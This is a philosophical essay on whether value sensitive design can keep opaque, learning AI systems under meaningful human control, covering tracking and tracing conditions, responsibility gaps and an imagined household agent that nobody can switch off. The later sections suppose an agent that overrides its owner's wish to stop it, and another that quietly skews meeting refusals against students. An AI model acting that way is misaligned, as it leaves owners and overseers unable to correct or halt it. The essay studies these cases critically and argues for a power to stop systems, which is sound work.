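# Value sensitive design and meaningful human control over opaque AI agents

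## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Value sensitive design is a method for building technology in which designers find out whom a product will affect and what those people care about, then turn the answers into requirements for the product. Some philosophers and engineers argue that building the values of the people concerned into an autonomous system also keeps it under meaningful human control, even when its workings are hard to inspect. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions with little human intervention. Control over such a machine is meaningful when it leaves somebody morally responsible for what the machine does.

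In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, philosopher of technology Steven Umbrello and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A self-driving car swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. Its designers review the program but cannot trace the decision path that led to the swerve. Umbrello and Yampolskiy ask whether it makes sense to punish the car, and whether anyone could in good conscience blame designers who never programmed such a response.

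The car did what nobody wanted, and nobody can explain why. These problems are separate, because an engineer might quickly find the cause of some other fatal swerve, and a car whose decisions nobody can explain might drive safely for years.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn started value sensitive design. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) date its development from the mid 1990s and list browser privacy, implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice among its applications. The founders use "value" to mean anything a person or group considers important in life. This includes morning tea and nice manners, though they care most about values with moral weight, such as privacy or fairness.

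Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide the work into three investigations, which designers repeat and feed into one another:

- A conceptual investigation asks whom the design affects, which values are at stake, and how to trade them off when they conflict.
- An empirical investigation studies the people. Designers interview, survey, observe or experiment, to learn how those people understand the values and whether they act as they say they do.
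- A technical investigation studies the technology itself, either to see which values its existing features help or hinder, or to build new features in support of a chosen value.

Their clearest example concerns cookies, the small files through which a website recognises a returning visitor. The team first broke the concept of informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. It then used those criteria to assess five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. Both browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and gave users no information about the harms or benefits of a particular cookie. So the team rebuilt part of Mozilla, the open-source code behind Netscape. A new sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red for third parties and green for the rest, and users could click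 a cookie to open its controls.

Evaluations during this work showed that users who face a stream of consent requests become numb to them, or start accepting and declining by rote, and then their consent means nothing. The original concept had missed this problem, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The definition of the value changed along with the software, which is what the founders mean by calling the method iterative.

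Friedman and colleagues also want designers to consider people other than the customer. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else affected by its use. Kahn's group studied large screens that could give a windowless office a live view of a public plaza. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, who didn't know their images were being shown, were indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 of the people in the plaza and interviewed 30 at length. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. In the driving case, Umbrello and Yampolskiy count pedestrians as indirect stakeholders, whom designers would miss if they consulted only drivers.

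UrbanSim, another of the founders' projects, is directly relevant to opaque machines. It is a simulation that forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its builders committed to accountability, meaning that people on any side of a planning dispute should be able to judge whether the model is valid. To make this possible, they simulated individual households, businesses and property developers, avoided more abstract and opaque techniques, and released the source code. They also started the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, ran it forward to 1994, and compared the forecast with what had happened. The correlation for employment was 0.917, measured over a radius of one grid cell.

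When the founders needed outsiders to be able to check a system, they chose techniques that outsiders could follow. Anyone extending the method to opaque agents has to do without that option or find a substitute.

### Kinds of opacity

A component is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot tell by inspecting it why it produces its outputs. Opacity can have quite different causes, with different remedies.

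Sometimes a system is opaque because its manufacturer keeps the code secret. Umbrello and Yampolskiy see some reason for this, since full disclosure could help people tamper with the system and discourage companies from innovating. An inspector with legal access can still examine the code.

Umbrello (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, observes that someone who runs a house by voice command may lack the expertise to understand why the devices do what they do. He thinks the devices can still be under human control, because designers or help-desk staff may understand what the user does not. In that case, control and responsibility can lie with them.

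Neither remedy is much use with a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that somebody wrote. Among the algorithms that Umbrello and Yampolskiy list for driving decisions is adaptive boosting. Engineers who use it train many small classifiers in turn, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and then combine the votes. For a yes-or-no decision about an input x, the output is the sign of the sum

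α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)

where h_t(x) is the vote of one small classifier, either +1 or −1, and α_t is the weight that it received in training. Each term may be a trivial test on a single sensor reading, and anybody can read it. With several hundred terms, the sum need not correspond to any rule that a person had in mind. A large neural network is harder still, because it does not even break down into little tests.

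Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention a driver who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as a piece of the sky. Identifying this error does not explain why the car misclassified that truck, or which other trucks it would misclassify.

The pedestrian case involves opacity of this last sort. Nothing in it suggests that the designers lack access to their own code or the skill to read it, yet they still cannot reconstruct the swerve, so Umbrello's point about the help desk does not apply to them. He partly concedes this when he writes that other people may well understand the black box, adding in brackets "although not always".

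### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report three main objections to such weapons. The first is that near-future robots will not be able to draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a human being lives. The third is that it may be difficult or impossible to hold any soldier responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident.

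Campaigners and officials condensed these worries into a single principle, meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their version from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Under this version, humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal operations, and therefore morally responsible for them. A 2015 open letter, whose signatories included about 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under such control. But people agreed partly on the wording alone, because policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant and so could not derive laws or design guidelines from it.

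The objection about soldiers who escape responsibility also applies more generally. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Andreas Matthias (2004), who wrote about responsibility for the actions of learning automata, and Robert Sparrow (2007), among others. The gap concerns blame more than compensation. Some forms of liability require little beyond a causal link, so a court could probably make the carmaker pay for the pedestrian's death. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and it is hard to find anyone in the story who had all four with respect to the swerve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if a legislature named a culprit in advance, the attribution might be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

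Their own answer sets two conditions for control. The tracking condition requires that the system's behaviour change as the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts change. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both its capabilities and effects and that others may hold them to account for it. Having a human present or a button within reach is not enough. They present both conditions as requirements for designers and name value sensitive design as one of their models. Umbrello built on this by proposing value sensitive design as the way to meet the conditions.

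### The argument for vehicles and for smart homes

Umbrello and Yampolskiy apply the method to the code that chooses a vehicle's actions. Designers consult the stakeholders, settle on values such as safety and transparency, and write the decision code in explicit rules. They can then use formal verification to show that the code does not violate those values. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated property in every case its model covers. Umbrello and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this covers the controller code but not the rest of the vehicle's system.

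Umbrello's discussion of smart homes starts from a lawsuit. John Baker Orange, of Alabama, bought an internet-connected Ring camera in July 2019. A stranger later spoke through the device, commenting on Orange's children as they played basketball in front of the house. Orange sued, complaining that Ring had neither implemented two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, nor pushed its customers to use strong passwords. Umbrello sees an accountability gap because Orange did not understand that an outsider could get in this way and may not have known that any protection existed. The camera also brought two of his longer-term purposes into conflict, automating the security of his home and keeping his family safe. Umbrello argues that if the designers had worked from Orange's values, they could have had the camera prompt him during installation to turn on two-factor authentication,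 with a short explanation of the risk.

This example makes a good case for value sensitive design, but it has little to do with opaque agents. It involves no learned component, and a competent engineer could have identified the fault and its fix before the first camera shipped.

Umbrello imagines a homeowner, Mary, who lets a digital assistant run her household and learn her habits. One day she finds that it has bought three times as much broccoli as usual. It may have noticed that she was eating more broccoli and bought enough to last, or it may have followed a diet plan she had logged in her fitness app. Umbrello says that the purchase responds to Mary's reasons in either case, but that this does not yet put the assistant under meaningful human control. An explanation of the purchase would bring it closer to such control, he says, even if only specialists could read it.

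The example is more awkward for him than he admits, because both accounts fit the same purchase. If nobody can tell which account, if either, is correct, nobody knows what the assistant will buy when the diet ends.

Neither paper numbers its steps. Put in order, the argument that they share runs roughly like this:

1. Designs embody values.
2. Designers can elicit stakeholders' values and turn them into requirements.
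3. If engineers build a system to those requirements, it acts on them, in new situations too.
4. People can check that it does so, and can understand the system well enough to answer for it.
5. A system that meets the tracking and tracing conditions is under meaningful human control.

Premises 3 and 4 between them are what get a system past the tracking and tracing conditions, and premise 5 turns that into control.

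Friedman and colleagues, who founded the method, would put premise 1 more cautiously. They hold that a product's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, and that the rest depends on the people who use it. They therefore reject the idea that values are simply "inscribed into technology". This qualification poses little difficulty for a web browser, where the user is making choices. It may pose more for a self-driving car, which leaves the user much less to do.

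Premise 5 is also a stronger claim than its source supports. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call each condition necessary for meaningful human control, but do not claim that the two together are sufficient. Umbrello also calls them necessary, but then writes as though agents who satisfy both conditions have control. A third condition, not yet identified, might also be necessary.

### Is the method enough, or does it only help?

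A reader can take the argument to support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that following value sensitive design properly is enough to put the resulting system under meaningful human control. The weak claim is that the method brings the right people and questions in early and makes control easier to achieve.

The vehicle paper, *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, has sentences of both sorts. The introduction to its later draft presents the method as a framework for building in human values "and thus retaining meaningful human control". The earlier draft lacks the "thus". Other revisions soften the claims. Umbrello and Yampolskiy first wrote that their rule-based approach could "dissolve opacity", and later that it "provides transparency". The later abstract also describes the method as a "potential starting point". Both abstracts conclude only that it gives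 designers a strong enough foundation to begin anticipating what a design will need.

The later draft does say that the proposed design preserves meaningful human control, but it says so about platoons, which are convoys of automated vehicles that follow a lead vehicle under human control. In their discussion, the authors admit that the design rules out built-in learning. They recommend further research on how the method could handle advanced machine learning, and say that whether this is feasible is outside their scope. This is a major exclusion, because the paper opens by describing black-boxed decision-making as perhaps the most critical difficulty in building autonomous systems, and the solution it works out is for systems that do not learn.

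Umbrello's smart-home paper follows a similar pattern. He concludes that designers can satisfy the necessary conditions for control by adopting the method, but he does not claim that they will. In the preceding section, he describes his case as one "solely for the conceptual feasibility" of the approach. He asks for real case studies and calls its success in engineering practice tentative.

The authors' considered position combines the weak claim with the claim that nothing in the idea of meaningful human control prevents designers from achieving it through value sensitive design. The strong claim appears in their phrasing, but they do not defend it. Critics who show that a carefully designed car could still escape human control have refuted only the strong claim.

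That does not make the weak version safe. Suppose that designers consult everyone, write excellent requirements, and hand the steering to a learned component that undetectably follows only some of those requirements. The method may have improved the dashboard, the warnings and the privacy settings, but it has not improved control over the steering.

### Which premises opacity threatens

Premises 1 and 2 hold well enough for opaque systems, because a design team can interview pedestrians and write down "stay off the pavement" without looking at the weights in a neural network. Premise 5 is a claim about what control consists in, so whether it is true is a philosophical question that doesn't depend on how the machine is built.

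Premise 4 most obviously fails, since an opaque component is by definition one that the responsible people cannot explain by inspecting it. They may still be able to test it from the outside, much as the UrbanSim team tested its forecast against fourteen years of history. Such testing can give good evidence about how a system behaves, but it is less clear that it gives anyone the understanding needed to answer for the swerve.

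Opacity is less directly connected to premise 3, because it does not itself make a component misbehave. An opaque component might keep the car off the pavement every time. But the learning process that usually produces opacity does threaten the premise. A learned driving system has to get the rule about the pavement from its training data, and it may learn a slightly different rule that gives the same answers on every street in the data. Opacity makes the difference hard to find before the car reaches a street where the two rules give different answers.

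The later draft of *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* advises designers to look for surprises of this kind by using prototypes and small-scale deployment. If a vehicle shows values that nobody foresaw, they should repeat the investigations. This is sensible advice, and it would have caught the missing login protection on Orange's camera. However, it catches a wrongly learned rule only if the trial happens to include a street where that rule causes a mistake.

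## What it takes for a human to be in control of an autonomous system

According to the argument's fifth premise, a system that meets the tracking and tracing conditions is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took both conditions from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. That theory explains much about the conditions, including why neither mentions an off switch.

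### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. They do so because compatibilism allows that a person can still be responsible after handing a decision to a machine. Philosophers who tie responsibility to a special human power to act free of prior causes may conclude that it disappears whenever someone hands over a decision.

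The version they adopt comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. This requires the mechanism behind the action, meaning the process that led her to act, to respond to reasons. It must be able to recognise and follow a strong reason to act, or not to act, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street whom she could rescue without serious risk, agree that she ought to go out, and still stay indoors. The phobia that keeps her there is part of her own mind, but it does not respond to the reason she accepts.

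The mechanism also has to be the agent's own. She must see, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may have moral reactions to her because of this. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets this requirement, because she knows that the coin is random and she cannot blame it for the result. A brainwashed person may reason quite flexibly and still fail to meet it, because she has grounds for not regarding the reasoning as hers.

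Fischer and Ravizza judge how a mechanism responds by asking what it would do in different circumstances. The agent need not be able to bring those circumstances about, because the question is only meant to identify what sort of mechanism it is.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on work in cognitive science and philosophy that describes the human mind as extending beyond the brain. On this view, unresponsive software plays roughly the same role for its designers and users as the phobia does for the agoraphobic. The designers and users start a process that does not respond to the reasons they would have acted on.

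### Tracking, and a program that looked at snow

To say what responsiveness requires of a machine, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their example is a television viewer who sees Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off, and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. In fact rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later the real match resumes and Federer wins that too. The viewer's belief is true and she has decent grounds for it, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick therefore adds two requirements to true belief. For a person S and a proposition P:

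- If P were false, S would not believe P.
- If P were true, S would believe P.

These are subjunctive conditionals, claims about what would happen if things were different. A series of correct beliefs does not establish them, because the person may have been lucky in which situations came up.

The same test works on a machine if its output takes the place of the belief. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a learning program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets new ones right every time. The program looks only for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not.

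| Photograph | Program's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

The program scores 100 per cent when the test photographs show only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, and zero when the backgrounds are swapped. Here P is the proposition "there is a wolf in this photograph". With a husky in snow, P is false but the program still answers "wolf", which violates Nozick's conditional about false propositions. With a wolf on grass, P is true but the program doesn't answer "wolf", which violates his conditional about true ones. The perfect score measured accuracy only on the photographs in the test, but tracking also depends on how the program would classify other photographs it might be given.

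The conditionals have to hold across "a great variety of possible worlds", but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work with probabilities, and they say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They don't say how to set this threshold or how strange a circumstance must be before designers may ignore it. For example, a husky in snow is obviously a fair test, but one that somebody has dyed grey might not be.

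Designers can also change which circumstances arise. On this account, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under control if separate lanes keep them out of its way. By the same reasoning, the snow detector would track wolves well enough in a park where wolves lived on snow and huskies were never on it. So the condition applies to a machine together with its surroundings, and moving the same machine elsewhere can take it out of human control.

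The wolf program only has to get a fact right, while an autonomous system also has to respond to the reasons that facts give people to act. A car that correctly detected every child on the road but ignored them when choosing its speed would fail to track those reasons.

In its full form, the tracking condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the moral reasons people have in a given situation. The adverbs add a requirement missing from Nozick's conditionals, which could be true of a machine that nobody had ever examined. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on how to turn the conditions into properties that developers can build for, drops the adverbs and requires only responsiveness. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, keeps them and holds that tracking fails if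 nobody can establish that the system is responsive.

The difference between the two wordings is large for an opaque component. Under the looser wording, the component might already meet the condition because it responds to human reasons, even if nobody knows that it does. The stricter wording requires somebody to show that it responds, which may be hard with learned systems. This conflates being in control with knowing that one is, but it fits the purpose of the account better, because people can hardly answer for a responsiveness that they only hope is there.

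### Reasons close to the action and far from it

A single movement of a car can serve many reasons at once. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged such reasons on a scale, which Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes and then revises in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Their example is a dual-mode vehicle, a car that can drive itself or let a human drive, as it steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway to get home, so that she can go to bed early, be rested the next day and do well in her profession. Steering right and leaving the motorway are proximal reasons, which are simple and close in time to the action. The plans and goals behind them are distal reasons. The car should respond to both kinds.

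Researchers have applied this idea to real cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes a version with four levels of reasons: operational ones such as steering, tactical ones such as overtaking, strategic ones such as going home, and moral ones such as respecting regulations. If a driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, the car has to change lanes in a way that this driver would consider smooth.

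A machine can respond well to proximal reasons but badly to distal ones. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a car that slows, merges and yields to pedestrians as it should, but does not respond to its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. They think the problem is worse for software agents that work on their own for days. In their main example, an agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It declines meetings on her behalf, each for a sound local reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The woman has a standing commitment to mentoring and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to set out their distal reasons before the agent starts.

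Proximal and distal reasons can also conflict. Suppose a driver who is late wants to overtake before a blind bend, but also plans to get home safely. If the car prevents her from overtaking, it overrides her immediate intention in favor of her longer-term plan. The distinction between proximal and distal reasons does not settle which the car should follow, but it allows that a car may be more fully under its driver's control when it overrides what she wants at that moment.

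### Tracing

The tracing condition is the machine counterpart of Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. It rests on the familiar idea that a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

With complex machines, someone other than the operator may be responsible. Modern airliners have systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and pilots normally defer to them in split-second emergencies, though they can override them. A pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the cockpit will let him do what he should. If he neglects this and later finds that he can't do it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that he may be responsible for the result. If he did check, and the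 fault lies in something he had to take on trust, responsibility may fall on the engineers or inspectors who failed him. They add that designers owe users a system that users can check.

The condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who fits two descriptions. This person

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
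- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to understand the machine's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Programmers might know those limits well but regard the machine's use as somebody else's responsibility, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the users are military commanders, but a carmaker and its customers could end up in the same position. This leaves a responsibility gap even if everyone involved means well.

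The tracing condition requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, but not of its inner workings. An engineer could know a great deal about how a car behaves at junctions without knowing why its neural network produces that behaviour. An opaque system can therefore meet the condition, but it fails if people cannot learn enough from the outside to predict what it will do.

### Influence, alignment and good behaviour

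Meaningful human control is different from being in the loop or affecting what a machine does. A worker who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does both, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count her as lacking meaningful control. She may have neither the information nor the options to make a better choice. People who are nowhere near the machine can have meaningful control, because the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. For example, a car that keeps to the speed limit against its driver's wishes could be under the meaningful control of its designers or of legislators.

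A system under human control can still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because that gives her an advantage. They argue that the weapon meets both conditions for control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she understands what it does and is plainly culpable. A car can also drive well without being under human control, if nobody both understands its capabilities and accepts responsibility for it.

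AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the goals or values people want it to. This resembles tracking but omits tracing. Veluwenkamp considers a proposal that a weapon is under meaningful control if it always picks the option with the fewest casualties. He calls this aim lofty but objects that it gives no way to tell who is responsible if the weapon kills somebody unjustly. Baum and colleagues likewise treat alignment as only one means of binding an agent to people's reasons. They combine it with restrictions built into the agent and restrictions imposed from outside, such as monitors that hand a decision back to a human.

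### Whose reasons, and which kind

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons must be human ones, but leave which human reasons count to be decided case by case. In their view, a self-driving car should always follow the written traffic rules, sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, and possibly not follow its owner's personal idea of good driving at all. People who disagree about these norms will also disagree about whether the car meets the tracking condition, and no measurement of the car can resolve their disagreement.

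Veluwenkamp found a further ambiguity in the word "reason". Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That belief and that desire are her motivating reason, the reason for which she acts. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whatever the person thinks. If the day is going to be dry, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. This distinction is separate from how distant a reason is from the action, since people can be mistaken about a career as well as about the weather.

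Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition concerns normative reasons. Several writers had read it as being about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza's theory is meant to explain, among other things, why an addict who cannot resist a drug lacks control. She has motivating reasons to take it, since she craves the high and believes that the drug will bring it, but she cannot respond to the normative reasons, the facts that count against taking it. If the account of machines draws its plausibility from this theory, machines must track normative reasons as well. Veluwenkamp therefore corrects Umbrello, who had wanted a smart home's climate control to vary with its user's moral reasoning. He would have it vary with her reasons, which her reasoning may get wrong.

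In value sensitive design, designers use interviews and surveys to learn what people care about and think they have reason to do. On the normative reading, the answers are fallible evidence of the reasons a system should track. If designers faithfully build a mistaken belief into the system, it will track the wrong reasons.

The normative reading also handles the unlawful attack poorly. The victims' lives are a reason against the attack whatever the commander thinks, and her weapon cannot respond to that reason. It would therefore seem to fail the tracking condition, although she is obviously to blame. A defender could reply that the mechanism includes the commander, who was able to respond to the reasons against attacking but chose to ignore them, as ordinary wrongdoers do. This reply gives the right verdict, but it lets a human's responsiveness make up for the machine's lack of it, which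 helps only where a human is still deciding something.

Veluwenkamp himself raises another difficulty. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Others are agent-neutral, meaning that they hold for everybody. If the visit matters only for the happiness it produces, visiting anyone else would be equally worthwhile if it produced as much. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. But supporters of the tracking condition want to use it to find out who is responsible, by asking whose reasons the machine follows. That question has no answer if the operator and the designer have all the same reasons.

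He sees three ways to avoid this problem. Supporters can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but lose Fischer and Ravizza's support. Or they can assign responsibility through tracing instead of tracking, the option he prefers.

Baum and colleagues think that tracking can still help identify who is responsible. The reasons their correspondence agent should follow apply to its owner because of her roles. She has to keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. This is so even if the norms ultimately rest on considerations that hold for everyone. They accept that their answer restricts the account to cases in which somebody has such a role. It suits an assistant with one owner better than a car,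 whose driver, maker and regulator all have roles that bear on the same swerve. Veluwenkamp's solution covers more cases, but it makes responsibility for an opaque machine depend entirely on somebody's understanding of it.

### Responsiveness without the power to intervene

The tracking condition does not require that a person be able to step in, though many people would regard that ability as central to control. Liu and Xu (2025) include it in their definition in *Human-controllable AI*, which requires that people understand how a system decides and have effective means of correcting it when it drifts from its goals or threatens serious harm. Sven Nyholm's proposal to think of humans as supervisors of autonomous systems, which Veluwenkamp mentions, suggests a similar requirement, since supervising a system involves being able to change what it does.

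But people often build autonomous machines so that they will not have to step in. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a paradox in which technology gives people more and more control over their surroundings but also creates risks they can barely control. They cite Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people use autonomous technologies to gain control. The airliner's collision system shows why this can make sense. A pilot who deferred to it would give up control of the next few seconds for a better chance of controlling where the flight ends. A rule requiring human approval for every action would forbid such deference, even where it saves lives.

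Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either a harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine are indirectly to blame. In the case of the pedestrian on the pavement, either everyone took proper care and her death was a terrible accident, or somebody should have built, tested or regulated the car better. They think the discussion has focused on the wrong problem, and that what matters is whether the car exposed her to a morally acceptable level of risk.

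A later paper, *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), defines a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should have or imitate. Meaningful human control is only one of the four ways it lists to close such gaps, along with safety engineering, social control, and making artificial agents into moral agents. If this view is right, premise 5 could be true but matter less than it seems to, because a well-engineered car might be acceptable without meeting the two conditions, and a car that met them might still be too dangerous.

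Their argument is less help to the people who have to assign blame. Veluwenkamp had earlier distinguished whether the right person is responsible from whether anyone can know who that person is. Opaque learning algorithms can make it impossible to know who is at fault, even when someone is. It would be little help to the pedestrian's family to hear that the blame must lie somewhere along the supply chain.

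### One phrase, several demands

Some of these disputes persist because people use the phrase "meaningful human control" to ask for different things. Liu and Xu observe that it still has no universally accepted definition, and they cite Robbins, who analyses "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately. "Meaningful" may describe the person, who must then have the right abilities, or the control, in which case she needs enough time and information to use it. The human could be a designer, an operator, a government official, or a pedestrian who wants to be able to tell whether an autonomous car has detected her. People may want control over the training data, over what the system can do, or over whether such a system should be used at all.

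The tracking and tracing conditions mostly concern how a system behaves and whether someone is responsible for it. A car could meet both conditions without giving a pedestrian any control.

Philosopher Jovana Davidovic goes at the problem from the other end. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, asks what the control is for, and finds five purposes that call for different arrangements:

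- **Safety and precision.** People should put the human wherever tests show that she prevents most harm.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Institutions have more freedom about where to put her, and even an arbitrary assignment may do if it is clear.
- **Morality and dignity.** On most accounts of dignity, a human has to be the final link before a machine kills somebody.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** The people affected need to understand enough to object, as when a prisoner challenges the risk score in a parole decision.
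- **Institutional stability.** The mere appearance of control may be enough, as with a backup driver who makes a car no safer but reassures the public. Davidovic takes no position on whether this is a good reason.

Davidovic disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about responsibility. They warn that it would be unfair to blame someone who lacked knowledge or opportunity, so they think a clear but arbitrary assignment of responsibility cannot close the gap. They also link safety and responsibility, since they want people who are able and willing both to prevent harm and to answer for it. Davidovic gives reasons to doubt that the two always go together. A self-driving car may prevent the most deaths when no human touches the controls, while the person who answers for the car needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about it.

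### An agent that nobody can stop

Suppose that Mary, the homeowner with too much broccoli, replaces her assistant with an agent that serves her values perfectly. It notices any change in her health, plans or budget and adjusts. The designer understands what the agent can do and accepts that others may hold him to account. But nobody, including the designer, can switch it off or overrule it. Is the agent under meaningful human control?

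Whether Mary is in control depends first on what the agent does when she tells it to stop. If it has to track her motivating reasons, these include her wish to stop it. An agent that carried on would therefore fail the tracking condition, while one that obeyed would not be unstoppable. So on this reading, an unstoppable agent cannot meet the tracking condition, at least once Mary wants it to stop.

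If the agent tracks normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp recommends, it stops only when there is good reason to. Mary may be wrong tonight, as Alida was about the rain. The agent would then carry on against its owner's wishes while still meeting both conditions.

A defender of premise 5 might say that Mary has good reason to want the final say in her own house, even if she sometimes uses it badly. An agent that served her values perfectly would then give her that, so the story contradicts itself. This seems right for most people, but it doesn't work for somebody who bought the agent to hold her to a savings plan and who, on reflection, would rather not be able to interfere.

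Another defence is to accept the result. The account is meant to identify the kind of control that keeps people responsible, and people are responsible here, Mary for taking the agent on and the designer for making it. Fischer and Ravizza never required that an agent be able to bring about the alternatives. But a person who throws a stone is also responsible for where it lands, even though she does not control it in flight.

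Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may have wanted more than this. They write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes. However, their formal condition requires only understanding, and a designer could take all of those steps before launch. If control includes the power to change course afterwards, it needs a third condition, which is that someone can correct or stop the system while doing so still makes a difference. This condition need not cover every action. The collision system could still act on its own in a split second, provided that someone could withdraw it from service if it proved unreliable.

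Without that addition, premise 5 is defensible as a claim about who is responsible for a system, but false as a claim about who can still intervene. For Mary the difference is mostly one of authority, because in the story her agent is guaranteed to make no mistakes. No designer of a learned system can guarantee that, and an owner who cannot stop such a system has to live with any errors it learned.

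## How stakeholder values become design requirements

The agent that nobody could stop served Mary's values only by stipulation. With a real machine, somebody has to find out what the people concerned value and turn the answers into something engineers can build. According to premises 1 and 2, this is possible because designs embody values and designers can elicit stakeholders' values and write them as requirements. Both premises are broadly true, but less follows from them than it seems.

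### Can a design embody a value?

Some philosophers hold that technology is morally neutral. A bread knife, for example, can be used to cut bread or to kill somebody, and in their view the good or evil lies entirely with the person using it.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed that an object embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and if, for that reason, using it properly promotes the value. Proper use means following the use plan, the way of using the object that its designers had in mind. On this definition, a sea dike embodies safety from flooding, but a bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being, however much its designers cared about that value, because using the pacemaker doesn't help the patient.

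The value that designers intend may differ from the value their product embodies, and both may differ from what happens once people use it. *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, makes a similar distinction between designers' values, the values that a technology explicitly supports, and the values of its stakeholders. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on a lecture by van de Poel, mentions, for example, that efficient light bulbs saved less energy than people had expected because buyers put more lamps in more places.

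Cases like this lead some critics to say that use, not design, determines which values a technology serves. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, grants that this is partly true but replies that design determines which actions are open to users. His reply is close to the view of the method's founders, and it seems enough to refute the claim that technology is strictly value-neutral.

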